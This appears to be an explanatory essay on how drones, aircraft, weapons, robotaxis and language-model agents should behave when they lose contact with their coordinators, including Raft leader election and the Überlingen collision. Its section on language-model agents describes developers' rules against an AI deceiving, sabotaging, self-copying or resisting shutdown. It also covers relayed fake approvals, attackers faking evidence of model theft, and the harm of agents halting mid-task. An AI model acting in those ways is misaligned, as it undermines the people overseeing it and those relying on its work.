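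Drones must enter the corridor at different times, because two that enter at once will collide. *Theory of Scene* (2026) calls this problem the symmetry trap and reports that agents do better when they reason from the scene they share than when they try to predict one another. For a fleet, a rule based on numbers is simpler, like the one that prevented deadlocks in the fork puzzle. If each drone always takes the slot that matches its number, so that drone 4 takes the fourth, no drone has to guess when the others will enter.

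Such a rule works only if every drone applies it to the same facts. Suppose that, to avoid wasting slots, the operator has the drones still flying divide them in order of number. Drone 2 crashes. Drone 5 hears about it and moves up to the fourth slot, but drone 4 doesn't hear and stays in that slot. Both have followed the rule, but they enter the corridor at the same time. The fishers of Alanya avoided this problem by agreeing on one list in one room and leaving a copy with the mayor and the local police.

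A new timetable can cause the same collision if it reaches only seven of the twelve drones before the link fails. As with changes to quotas, a drone must confirm that it has given up a slot before another may use it. During an outage, the drones should keep to the last timetable changed in this way and leave drone 2's slots empty, which wastes one passage in twelve until contact returns.

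## Fallback rules in aircraft, weapons, robotaxis and AI agents

Quotas and timetables limit what a drone may use during an outage, but not how long it should carry on. Its battery runs down, and its last instructions become less reliable as the flood moves. Operators usually plan for this with the fallback steps mentioned earlier: continue, hold, withdraw and stop. Government rules for aircraft and weapons cover parts of this series, as do an industry standard for driverless cars and AI companies' documents on how their models should behave.

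### From continuing to stopping

Suppose a drone in zone A is carrying ten doses to clinic 4 when it loses contact. Its lease on the delivery covers the whole flight, and the operator has programmed these steps:

| Step | What the drone does | What moves it to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Delivers the ten doses | It finishes the delivery, or its lease ends |
| Hold | Waits on the clinic's roof | Thirty minutes pass, or its battery falls to a set reserve |
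| Withdraw | Flies to its refuge, a field that no other drone uses | It arrives, or it can't get there |
| Stop | Lands, turns off its motors and transmits its position | Contact returns, or a person collects it |

At every step, the drone must not enter the corridor outside its own slot or promise more than its quota. Each step only removes activities.

The time since last contact matters because instructions go out of date. An order to supply clinic 4 is probably still right after five minutes, but after five hours the patients may have moved to another building. An instruction to turn in the corridor goes out of date within a minute. A single time limit would therefore be too long for some instructions and too short for others.

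One reason to try holding first, then withdrawing, then stopping is that each is harder to reverse than the one before. A drone on a clinic's roof can take off again as soon as the coordinator returns. If it lands in a field and turns off its motors, somebody may have to go out and fetch it.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. If a drone carrying insulin holds its position, a patient at the next clinic who needs the insulin within the hour may not get it in time.

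### When acting beats waiting

A rough calculation, here with invented numbers, can combine these considerations. Suppose a drone is waiting on the roof of clinic 4 with medicine that clinic 5 needs. Both clinics are in zone A, so the drone may make the trip without permission. There is a 2% chance that clinic 5's landing pad has flooded since the coordinator's last message. If it has, making the trip would lose the drone and the medicine, which counts as 500 units of harm. Each minute of waiting counts as 1 unit, because patients go without the medicine. The coordinator has current reports on the landing pads, so waiting to hear from it removes the risk.

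Flying at once has an expected cost of 0.02 × 500 = 10. Waiting costs 1 for each minute until contact returns, so acting beats waiting only when contact will be gone for more than ten minutes. In general, if a wrong act has probability p and costs C, and waiting costs w a minute, the drone should act only if the remaining outage will last longer than:

pC ÷ w

The threshold is lower when an action is easier to reverse. If the drone could spot the flood from the air and turn back, a mistake might cost 50 in wasted battery, and the threshold would be one minute. The threshold is also lower when the patient's need is more urgent. If waiting cost 20 a minute, the original flight would be worth the risk after half a minute.

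The formula should choose only among actions the drone already has permission to take. Otherwise, a high enough estimate of the harm from waiting could justify entering the corridor without a turn. An error in that estimate would then be enough to cause a collision.

A drone can't look up how long an outage will last, but its operator can study past ones. Suppose nine in ten end after two minutes and the tenth lasts an hour. The three obvious policies then have these average costs:

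| Policy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Fly at once | 10 |
| Wait for contact, however long it takes | 7.8 |
| Wait two minutes, then fly if contact is still missing | 3 |

The short wait works best because it shows the drone which kind of outage has occurred. After two minutes of silence, the drone can expect another 58 minutes, far above the ten-minute threshold. If an outage were instead equally likely to end in any minute, however long it had already lasted, the drone would learn nothing by waiting two minutes, and it should either fly at once or wait until the outage ends.

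*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) develops a much fuller version of this idea. In most earlier research, an agent chose once whether to decide for itself or to ask a person and wait. In a team, waiting can hold up everyone who depends on the decision if the person never answers, but an agent that decides alone to avoid a delay may decide badly.

Scerri and colleagues instead let an agent plan a sequence of steps. At each step, it can try to decide for itself (A), hand the decision to a human (H) or change the team's arrangements to buy time (D). In the sequence ADAH, the agent first tries to decide alone. If it can't do so in time, perhaps because it is busy with more important work, it tells its teammates to expect a delay and tries again. If it still has no decision, it hands the decision to a human. Each change of plan inconveniences the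 team, so one long delay may be better than several short ones.

An office system at the University of Southern California used the method for more than six months. Each researcher had a software agent, called Friday, that helped reschedule meetings, find speakers and order meals. One of its hardest tasks was judging whether its user would reach a meeting on time. Asking too often annoyed people, but a wrong guess could waste the time of everyone at the meeting. Friday could postpone the meeting while it waited for its user's reply.

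In experiments with the method, agents made more decisions alone when the penalty for changing the team's plans was very low or very high, and fewer when it was moderate. An operator therefore can't assume that reducing the penalty for delays will always make agents more willing to ask.

A drone that has lost every link can't tell other agents about a delay, as Friday could, so it must gain time in ways that need no messages, such as landing on a roof or skipping its own slot in the corridor. Friday's users also found that they wanted to prevent certain actions outright, so the researchers added safety constraints that the calculation could not override, and the drones' invariants need the same protection.

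### Pilots who lose their radio

eCFR's *IFR operations*, part of the US government's online code of regulations, sets out a detailed aviation rule for lost contact in section 91.185 of Title 14. The rule applies to pilots flying under instrument flight rules, which let them fly through cloud while air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

If the pilot can see well enough to fly by sight, the rule is to do so and land as soon as practicable. The pilot can then avoid other aircraft without a controller's help. If cloud makes this impossible, the pilot follows a ranked list of routes:

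1. Fly the route that the controller last assigned.
2. If the controller was steering the aircraft towards a particular point or route, fly straight there.
3. Without an assigned route, fly the one that the controller said to expect.
4. If the controller mentioned none, fly the route in the flight plan.

For each part of the route, the pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one assigned, the legal minimum for instrument flight and any that the controller said to expect. Suppose the controller assigned 8,000 feet and gave no other altitude to expect. If the minimum rises to 11,000 feet over mountains and then falls to 6,000, the pilot climbs to 11,000 and afterwards returns to 8,000. Descending to 6,000 would be legal over the lower terrain, but the controller would not expect it.

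The rule also fixes when to descend. If the controller gave a time to expect further clearance, the pilot starts descending as close to that time as possible. Otherwise, the pilot uses the arrival time calculated from the flight plan. An aircraft that arrives early has to wait, even if the runway looks free on all its instruments.

This makes a silent aircraft predictable. According to *Two‐way Radio Communications Failure*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), controllers assume the pilot is following section 91.185. They can therefore move other traffic out of the way without hearing from the pilot. As with a lease, both sides know what will happen next because they learned the same rule before losing contact.

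A pilot who loses radio contact in cloud may not choose a shortcut, a more comfortable altitude or an earlier landing. However, another regulation lets pilots break the flight rules as far as an emergency requires, so a pilot with an engine on fire need not circle until the planned arrival time. The FAA leaves it to the pilot to decide whether losing the radio is itself an emergency. Coast Guard crews flying over New Orleans had the same kind of standing authority.

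The rule works well when one drone loses its link but the coordinator is still working. If zone A's drones kept to their last assigned routes and times, the coordinator could steer the others around them. The rule works less well when the coordinator itself fails, because nothing is left to redirect the other drones. Twelve drones all following their last instructions will stay apart only if those instructions had no conflicts through the end of every flight.

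### Drones that lose their link

Section 107.19 of the US aviation regulations requires the remote pilot of a small drone to ensure that it will pose no undue hazard to people, property or other aircraft if the pilot loses control of it for any reason, but does not specify how. Larger uncrewed aircraft can transmit the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers that the control link has failed, and then fly a route programmed before take-off.

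Operators fill in the details through the manufacturer's settings. With the PX4 autopilot, for example, they can choose in advance whether a drone that loses its data link will hold its position, return, land or cut its motors. The operator has already weighed the value of the cargo against the risk to people below, so the drone has almost nothing left to decide.

Returning home is a common fallback, and it usually works well for a single drone over open country. The twelve depot drones can't all use it, because they would converge on the corridor. Under the timetable described earlier, some would have to hover near the entrance for more than 20 minutes, in the same airspace and with partly drained batteries.

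That is why the table of steps gives every drone its own refuge. The operator divides landing places among the drones in advance, as it does doses, so they can withdraw without exchanging messages. If a drone's refuge floods, it must not use its neighbour's, which may be occupied by the time it arrives. It needs a second refuge of its own or enough battery to search for open ground.

### Weapons that lose contact

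For weapons, the main concern is that a machine might choose whom or what to attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only targets that a human operator has selected. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first edition of US Directive 3000.09, required designers to make sure that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles would not select and attack a target that an authorised operator had not already chosen if communications failed or became unreliable.

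*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of a munition that can keep pursuing a target after losing its link, because the operator had already selected that target. It may not select a new target, just as the drones may continue an assigned delivery but not take on a new one.

The clause was a condition for ordinary approval, but designers could ask for an exception. Three senior officials had to approve any weapon that fell outside the policy before formal development and again before the armed forces could use it.

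The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that edition and has no such clause, but it generally requires senior approval for any weapon with an autonomous mode. That would include a weapon that began choosing its own targets when its link failed. Exceptions include some supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles against objects such as missiles.

The 2023 edition also requires a weapon to complete an attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from its operator before continuing. A weapon without a link can't get more input, so it has to break off, and its permission to attack expires much as a lease does. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 edition, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the limit on area is new. He concludes that the department can't field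 autonomous weapons without limits on time and area.

A second change makes the link more important. Under the old edition, supervised weapons could skip senior review only if they defended places or vehicles with people in them. Scharre explains that those people could turn off a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The new edition lets a weapon defend a base from somewhere else over a network. If the network fails, there may be nobody close enough to turn the weapon off.

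A supervised weapon is defined as one whose operators can step in and end an attack even when the system fails, and the Department of Defense lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure. On a strict reading, a distant weapon would have to cease fire when its link broke unless it could receive the order some other way, though the department's directive does not state this explicitly. The directive also says that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets", so, like the choice rule, it treats inaction as a harm. If jamming alone could stop a base's defences from firing, an enemy would have a strong reason to jam them.

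The policy may soon change again, because a presidential memorandum ordered an update on 5 June 2026. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary in a letter a week later how the department would limit the risks if the revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced the role of human judgement. The update was still pending in late July, according to Tan.

### The minimal risk condition

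Driverless cars have a fallback called the minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for driving automation, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. A car might reach it by pulling off the road, driving back to a depot, or stopping in its lane.

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects that this requires too little. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he describes four years of pressing for a "floor" in the standard, a minimum level of safety that a stopped car must reach. Without one, a car in the middle of a junction and a car in a parking bay may both count as having reached the condition.

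The answer also affects a car's classification. A car at level 4 of the standard can reach a minimal risk condition by itself, while one at level 3 depends on a person to take over on request. Smith argues that a robotaxi belongs at level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote help. If it just pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, level 3 is arguably the better label.

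The rules for pilots and weapons mainly limit what a disconnected system may do. The minimal risk condition sets one such limit for cars, which may not continue a trip they can't complete safely. It specifies much less about what a car must still be able to do, such as clear a junction. The two robotaxi incidents show why a fleet needs both limits and required abilities.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

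The blackout cut power to nearly a third of the city. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and the emergency department advised residents to stay at home. The backlog described earlier kept some of Waymo's cars waiting for confirmation, which added to the jams.

Before Waymo published its account, Smith suggested several possible causes. The power cut might have taken down the wireless network, cutting the cars off from help. Remote staff might have been able to reach the cars but not to suggest anything they would accept. Or the company might have lacked a good way to sort, queue and reassign requests when there were too many, which could make delays grow faster than a staff shortage alone would. The backlog Waymo later described fits the last of these best, though it doesn't rule out that the others contributed.

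Such a backlog can quickly stop most of a fleet. Suppose 1,000 cars share a remote team that can answer 80 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car drives for about 20 minutes between requests, so the fleet sends about 50 a minute and the staff keep up. In a blackout, each car asks for help after every five minutes of driving. The staff can still release only 80 cars a minute, so at most 400 cars (80 × 5) can be moving at a time. The other 600 stand still, each waiting about seven and a half minutes for an answer (600 ÷ 80).

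Doubling the staff or halving the number of requests would get 800 cars moving. Before a blackout, a company can prepare to halve the requests, but it can hardly hire and train staff during one.

Waymo chose to reduce the requests for confirmation, which it had introduced early on as a precaution and found effective in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures, work with the mayor's office on preparedness and update its training for emergency crews, which more than 25,000 people had already taken.

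It is reasonable to let a car decide for itself when to cross a junction whose traffic lights are out. As at a four-way stop, the car only has to avoid the vehicles and people around it, and its sensors can usually detect them. It doesn't need data on what the other 999 cars in the fleet are doing.

The fix may allow some mistakes that a remote worker would have caught, and because the cars share software, many could make the same mistake on the same night. Waymo's account doesn't give the number of stalled cars, the length of the delays or the number of confirmations that changed what a car did. The last figure would help most in judging whether removing the checks was safe. Smith criticises the company for being slow to explain what happened in this and other incidents.

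Waymo withdrew its whole fleet by ordering the cars to pull over and park, but the order relied on a working link. If the mobile network had failed as well, each car would have needed its own instructions for finding a place to park and a set time to return to base.

In late 2024, a US Department of Transportation advisory committee, since disbanded by the department, had already recommended "break-the-glass" plans of this kind for emergencies. Smith and Matt Wansley had called for planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and retrieval crews, and roads blocked by automated vehicles. They wanted local officials to take part because those officials often know their streets best but have the least power over the companies.

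### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

When at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, the police and customer service gave the brief explanations described earlier, but neither said which component had failed.

They do suggest that one event affected many cars at once. Suppose each of 500 cars stopped for ten minutes once in every 1,000 hours, independently of the others. On average, only 0.08 cars would be stopped at any moment, and a hundred would practically never be stopped at once by chance. A company that tested its cars one at a time could therefore find each car's stops acceptable and never see many cars stop together, as happened in Wuhan.

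Stopping is safer for a single car than driving on with a serious fault, because the traffic can go round it. That assumption weakens as more cars stop. Imagine a district of 200 blocks, each with two lanes in the same direction, where every failed car stops in a random lane and no two stop in the same lane of the same block. A block closes when both its lanes have a stopped car:

| Cars stopped | Average number of blocks closed |
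|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 12.4 |

Ten times as many cars close about 110 times as many blocks, because closures depend on pairs of cars. The blockage would probably be worse on real streets, since queues behind a closed block spread to other blocks. Ambulances and the crews sent to retrieve the cars would meet the same closures as everyone else.

The choice rule must account for this. If one stopped car does the city 1 unit of harm a minute, a hundred may do 1,000 units a minute between them, or 10 each. With the earlier figures for a wrong act, moving then becomes better than waiting after one minute instead of ten. A car that has lost contact can't count the other stopped cars, but it can detect clues, such as a row of dark traffic signals or another robotaxi standing in the road ahead. The operator can also assume in advance that a lost link will affect many cars and calculate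 the harm of waiting accordingly.

A car with a broken brake or a failed camera still should not keep driving. But a car that has lost only its link, and can still sense the road and steer, should be able to clear the junction, reach the kerb and park on its own. Cars also need different places to go, because a hundred cars heading for the nearest car park will block its entrance. An operator could assign kerb space by district beforehand and instruct cars to avoid streets that are already full.

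### Rules for language-model agents

A team of language-model agents can lose its overseers even when the equipment works. The person who started a job may go home or forget about it while the agents keep working. AI developers have started to write down what their models should do when this happens.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) treats waiting as a real drawback. When Claude works alone on a long task, Anthropic wants it to look for ways to keep going, such as leaving a question for a person while it works on something else, or making choices that people can easily see and undo. It should be most careful just before a destructive step, because a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay then. If Claude notices that no human knows the work is still going on, it may close the work down in an orderly way or seek someone's attention before continuing.

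OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's equivalent document, relies more on limits that people agree to beforehand. An agent should work within a "scope of autonomy", which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and the points at which it must ask. The scope also needs a shutdown timer, a time or condition after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. Because the agent's permission expires like a lease, it doesn't have to detect that its overseer has gone. Permission for any helper agents needs to end by the same deadline, or they may continue after the main agent has stopped.

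A displaced overseer is closer to a captured coordinator. Anthropic's examples include someone stealing Claude's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or training it without authorisation. If Claude has strong evidence of this, Anthropic wants it to withdraw its help and become safely passive. Even then, it should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, resist being shut down or retrained, or choose new overseers for itself.

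Both companies also limit what an agent can authorise by passing on a message. Under Anthropic's rules, when an agent relays an approval it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, not as the approval itself. Authority can't grow as it passes down a chain, just as a wildfire commander can't delegate more power than the land's owner granted. Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, especially for harmful or irreversible actions, and be wary of claims of urgency. In OpenAI's scheme, text from a tool or a quoted document has no authority by default, unless someone with authority grants it some.

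Suppose a language-model agent takes the clinics' orders, and another agent tells it that the medical director has approved ten doses beyond zone A's quota. The agent can go ahead if the director's record confirms the approval and another zone has given up ten doses. If it can't reach the record, it should refuse, because a clinic will rely on the promise and the stock may not exist. It could accept a relayed request for a draft delivery plan with less checking, because the director can discard the draft later.

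These rules give agents less freedom than a pilot has. A pilot may break a rule in an emergency and justify it afterwards, whereas Anthropic would rather have Claude report that it can't complete a task than bypass a safeguard. This stricter approach is easier to defend for an agent whose judgement people can't yet check well, particularly when thousands of copies might make the same mistake at once. But it also requires the designers to anticipate emergencies.

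An AI agent that goes passive can cause harm by stopping, just as a stopped car can. An agent that halts halfway through moving patients' records between two databases may leave neither copy usable, and a hundred agents that halt together could shut down a hospital's booking system. An attacker might fake evidence that a model has been stolen in order to trigger such a halt. An operator can reduce the damage by dividing work into pieces that are safe to leave unfinished. For example, an agent can move one patient's record at a time and delete the original only after checking the copy.

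## Choosing a substitute coordinator and handing authority back

Quotas, timetables and fallback steps work without a leader, but they can't adapt to everything. An hour into an outage, two drones may have crashed and left their corridor slots empty, or zone B may need a drone that zone C could spare. The drones could choose one of the group to act as coordinator and reassign slots and drones. But they could end up with two substitutes, or a substitute and a working coordinator, giving different orders.

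### How Raft elects a leader

Groups of servers face the same problem when the one in charge stops. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, present a method called Raft. Among the drones, it would work like this:

1. One drone leads and sends heartbeats to the rest. Its leadership belongs to a numbered term.
2. A drone that hears no heartbeat before its timeout adds one to the term number, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
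3. Each drone votes for at most one candidate per term. It stores its vote before replying, so it can't vote again after a restart.
4. A candidate becomes leader if it gets votes from a majority of the whole fleet, including the drones it can't reach.
5. A drone that receives a higher term number adopts it. If that drone was leading, it steps down.

With twelve drones, a majority is seven. Two leaders in the same term would need 14 votes, so at least two drones would have to vote twice. This holds however slow the messages are and however wrong the drones are about who has failed, although bad timing can still leave the fleet without a leader.

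Two drones can still act as leader at the same time, each in a different term. Suppose drone 3 leads term 5 but loses contact when it flies behind a hill, and the others elect drone 8 in term 6. Drone 3 can't know this and keeps giving orders. Raft prevents conflicting decisions by counting a leader's decision only after a majority has stored it. Drone 3 can't get seven drones to store anything, because those that voted in term 6 reject messages from term 5. A drone must therefore enter the corridor only after seven drones have stored its permission to do so.

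The coordinator needs to follow the same rule. It runs in the cloud and is not one of the twelve voters, so if it loses contact with zones A and B but not C, the eight drones in A and B could elect a substitute while it kept commanding the four in C. The operator can prevent this by treating the coordinator's time in command as a term too, and requiring seven drones to store each of its fleet-wide decisions. This adds a round of messages even when the coordinator is working normally.

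A new leader must also have up-to-date records. In Raft, a server refuses to vote for a candidate whose last log entry comes from an earlier term than the server's own last entry, or whose log is shorter when those terms match. Suppose seven drones have stored a decision to give drone 2's empty slots to zone B. A candidate needs seven votes to win, so at least two must come from drones that stored the decision, and those drones would refuse a candidate that lacked it.

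If several drones stand at once, the vote may split so that none gets seven. Raft makes this rare by giving each server a random timeout, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds. Drones with patchy radio links would need much longer timeouts. *From Consensus to Chaos* (2026), an assessment of Raft's vulnerabilities, describes how slow messages or a broken link can start an election even while the leader is alive. If drone 9 spends an hour out of contact and stands for election every 30 seconds, it wins no votes but raises its term number by 120. When it returns, its higher term number forces a healthy leader to step down. Some versions of Raft avoid this by having a server check whether it could win before raising its term number.

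Raft assumes that servers fail by stopping, not by sending false messages. In a fleet of twelve, two hijacked drones that each voted twice could create two winners, though one could not. A hijacked drone might also win fairly and then give harmful orders. The substitute should therefore be limited to narrow powers, such as reassigning slots and drones, and should not be able to raise the limit of 60 doses. The operator can give any seven drones acting together standing authority to make these changes. An outage then gives the drones no new powers, and the election only decides which drone proposes the changes.

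### Split fleets and zone leaders

Whether the drones can elect a leader depends on how the flood divides them. A zone can also elect its own leader with three of its four votes.

| Drones that can reach one another | Fleet leader | Zone leaders |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve | Yes | A, B and C |
| A with B (8), C alone (4) | Yes, but C can't reach it | A, B and C |
| A, B and C all separate (4, 4 and 4) | None | A, B and C |
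| A with half of B (6), C with the other half (6) | None | A and C |

Crashed drones still count towards the twelve. If two of the eight drones in A and B stop responding, the remaining six can't elect a leader. They also can't remove the missing two from the member list and act as a majority of ten, because those two may still be running and in touch with C, forming a second group of six that could do the same. Raft requires overlapping majorities of the old and new member lists to change membership, so the fleet should remove crashed drones while seven can still agree to it.

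The twelfth vote adds little, since a fleet of eleven could also lose five drones and still elect a leader. The operator could give a thirteenth vote to the hatch at the depot. In a six-six split, the side in contact with the depot would then have seven votes, enough to elect a leader.

When no group has seven, the fleet faces a trade-off known as CAP, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. During a partition, a system that shares data can't both answer every request and keep its answers consistent. Suppose zone A reassigns a corridor slot, and a drone in zone C then needs to know who holds it. Zone C can wait for the link to return, which makes the system unavailable, or answer from its old record, which is now wrong.

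Hellerstein points out that the original proof of CAP covered only a stored value that must behave as if there were a single copy. The 2026 theorem on coordination leads to a broader result. A system can keep every permitted output both available and consistent during a partition if and only if its task passes the theorem's extended test for monotonicity. Logging sightings passes this test, but electing a leader fails because choosing one candidate permanently rules out the outcome in which the other wins.

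Raft gives up availability, so four isolated drones can't make a fleet-wide decision, however urgent, and if the fleet splits into three groups of four, no group can. Zone leaders limit this problem because many decisions affect only one zone. Zone A's leader can rearrange clinic visits, share A's unspent doses among its drones and decide which drone uses each of A's corridor slots. Changes to the timetable or to another zone's quota have to wait, and meanwhile each zone keeps to its existing quota and slots.

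The boundaries between the layers have to be exact. A fleet leader that A and B elect must not hand out C's doses or slots, since C is still using them. If C lends A a drone, C must remove it from its list before A adds it, or the two zone leaders may send it to different clinics. A zone that splits into two pairs has no leader.

### A fixed order of succession

The operator could avoid a vote by setting an order of succession, as US agencies do. For example, every drone could obey the lowest-numbered drone it can reach. If the coordinator has failed and drone 1 has crashed, drone 2 takes over as soon as the timeout ends. This method works even when only two drones are left and an election would be impossible.

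A succession list fails when the first drone in line is alive but out of reach. Suppose a three-way split separates zones holding drones 1 to 4, 5 to 8 and 9 to 12. Drones 1, 5 and 9 will each follow the list correctly and take command of their own zone, treating it as the surviving fleet. A lease can end the old coordinator's authority at a known time, but it gives drone 5 no information about whether drone 1 has already taken over.

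Ongaro and Ousterhout originally planned to rank the candidates in Raft's elections. A winner would still have needed a majority, so ranking did not risk producing two leaders. But a lower-ranked server had to stand again if a higher-ranked one failed, and if it stood too soon, it could undo progress towards electing a leader. After each adjustment they found new cases that went wrong, so they settled on random timeouts instead.

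Succession suits tasks in which a second leader would only waste effort, such as searching for a lost drone. The operator should require a majority for the corridor. The two methods also work well together. Drones with full batteries can have shorter timeouts, so that they usually stand for election first, but they still need seven votes to win.

### Conflicting orders over Überlingen

Two legitimate sources of orders can contradict each other even without an election. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each plane also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. When a collision threatens, the two TCAS units coordinate to give the crews opposite instructions, called "resolution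 advisories", one to climb and the other to descend.

BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev, which is starting down, and "descend" to the Boeing |
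| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS issues "increase descent" to the Boeing |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not notice |
| 8 | TCAS issues "increase climb" to the Tupolev |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two planes died. The Tupolev's copilot had pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and was also handling a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had disabled the visual conflict alert. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through by phone.

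FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* explains that both crews acted as their airlines had trained them. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller, while the Boeing's operator taught crews to follow TCAS. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which could support either approach. Yet ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, had stated in its 1997 training objectives that pilots should follow TCAS when it conflicted with a controller. ICAO reminded its member states of this in August 2002.

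A near-collision in January 2001 had also been a warning. A controller in Tokyo mixed up two flight numbers and told a Boeing 747 to descend. Its crew obeyed despite a TCAS advisory to climb, while the other aircraft was following its own advisory to descend. The pilots could see each other's aircraft and swerved in time, but the manoeuvre seriously injured nine people.

Three months after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. ICAO's strengthened rules took effect in November 2003. ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* instructs pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's order, and never to manoeuvre in the direction opposite to the advisory.

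According to the FAA, the aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS. They would probably also have missed if both had followed only the controller, because the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev was already about 1,100 feet below that when they hit. They collided because the Boeing crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev crew followed the controller. Giving TCAS priority is still the better choice, because it works when a controller is mistaken, overloaded or absent, and because controllers don't know about an advisory unless the pilot reports it.

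This priority is narrow. Pilots may not manoeuvre on the earlier traffic warning alone. Nor may they ignore an advisory because they think they can see the other plane, since the one they see may not be the one that triggered it. When following an advisory, they must depart from the controller's instructions as little as possible. Warnings of a stall or of nearby ground take precedence over TCAS.

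The rules also specify when control returns. Under the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller becomes responsible again for keeping the affected aircraft apart only after acknowledging the crew's report that the aircraft is back on its old clearance, or after issuing a new clearance that the crew acknowledges.

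Drones need a similar rule. If two of them are about to collide, they should agree on opposite manoeuvres, carry them out regardless of any leader's orders, report what they did, and then return to their instructions. Every drone must have this rule before any drone relies on it. If a software update reached only half the fleet, one drone might follow the coordinator while the other followed its collision-avoidance system, as happened with the two aircraft over Überlingen.

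### Handing authority back

Suppose the coordinator lost contact at 10.00, in term 4. Zones A and B then elected drone 3 in term 5, and zone C has been on its own. At 11.00, a message arrives that the coordinator is back.

The drones first need proof that the message is genuine. Drone 3 can send a new random number, and the coordinator returns it with a code that only its secret key can produce. A recording of an old message would contain the wrong number. If an intruder may have captured the coordinator and its key, staff must first install a new key and approve it with a separate key kept offline. The coordinator should also complete some test requests on time, since it may still have the fault that made it fail.

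At this point, drone 3 is still in charge. The coordinator's orders carry term number 4, so the drones reject them and reply with the number 5. Following Raft, the coordinator gives up its claim to lead and copies the records it missed. It then seeks seven votes for term 6, and drone 3 steps down when it learns of the new term. An order from term 4, such as permission to enter the corridor, may still be waiting in a queue. If it arrives at 11.20, the drones will reject it. They have to compare the numbers when they act, because an earlier check can go out of date, as it did when an old plan overwrote a newer one at AWS.

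Merging the records requires more than Raft's own method. A Raft leader makes every follower's log match its own, deleting any conflicting entries that a majority never stored. That is fine for a plan nobody has carried out. But if zone C used its quota to promise a clinic six doses, the clinic would still expect them after the entry was deleted. The coordinator should therefore replace outdated plans but keep every record of something that happened, including promises, deliveries, sightings and transfers. If each record has a unique label, the coordinator can combine the lists in any order and drop the duplicates.

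The merged list may show promises that the fleet can't keep. Suppose the zones promised 52 doses, all within their quotas, but a broken refrigerator ruined 20 of the 60 in stock. The drones have already collected 30 doses, which leaves 10 usable ones for the 22 still owed. The coordinator has to find 12 more elsewhere or decide which clinics will go short, and tell those clinics soon enough for them to make other plans. It should decide for the whole fleet, because zones acting separately might together cancel more than 12 doses.

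The drones can then return to central control, but not all at once. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a larger fleet's coordinator can handle 80 requests a minute, 50 new ones arrive each minute, and 600 are waiting. The backlog clears in 20 minutes:

600 ÷ (80 − 50) = 20

If each waiting agent repeats its request every ten minutes and the coordinator treats the repeats as new work, another 60 requests arrive each minute. The total is then 110 a minute, and the backlog grows even though the coordinator is working correctly.

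Something like this made the AWS outage of October 2025 much longer. AWS restored the failed database's addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but its service for renting virtual machines took another 11 hours and 25 minutes to recover fully. The first delay was the backlog of leases described earlier, which AWS had no established procedure for recovering from. Once engineers had cleared it, a second system had to send out the network settings that had piled up, and it fell behind for several hours. Engineers lifted their limits on incoming requests only gradually. In another affected service, they held back background tasks so that requests with a customer waiting could go first.

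Automatic recovery can also spread a failure. On 12 November 2026, a hidden Windows defect made servers that handle connections to Microsoft's email service stop responding under load. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), planned maintenance, traffic moved over from Teams and the North American peak together triggered the defect. The service automatically redistributed traffic in response to the lost capacity. This overloaded servers that were still working, and repeated attempts to reconnect complicated the recovery, according to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*, which uses data from the network-monitoring company Kentik.

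The drones' coordinator should therefore take back one zone at a time and check that it can keep up before adding the next. Drones should keep using the old timetable, with the lowest batteries and most urgent deliveries first. Each handover can follow the aviation rule. The drone reports its position and task, the coordinator sends an order with the new term number, and the drone follows its local instructions until it acknowledges that order. If the link keeps dropping, the coordinator should wait until it has been steady for several minutes, or the drones will keep changing leaders.

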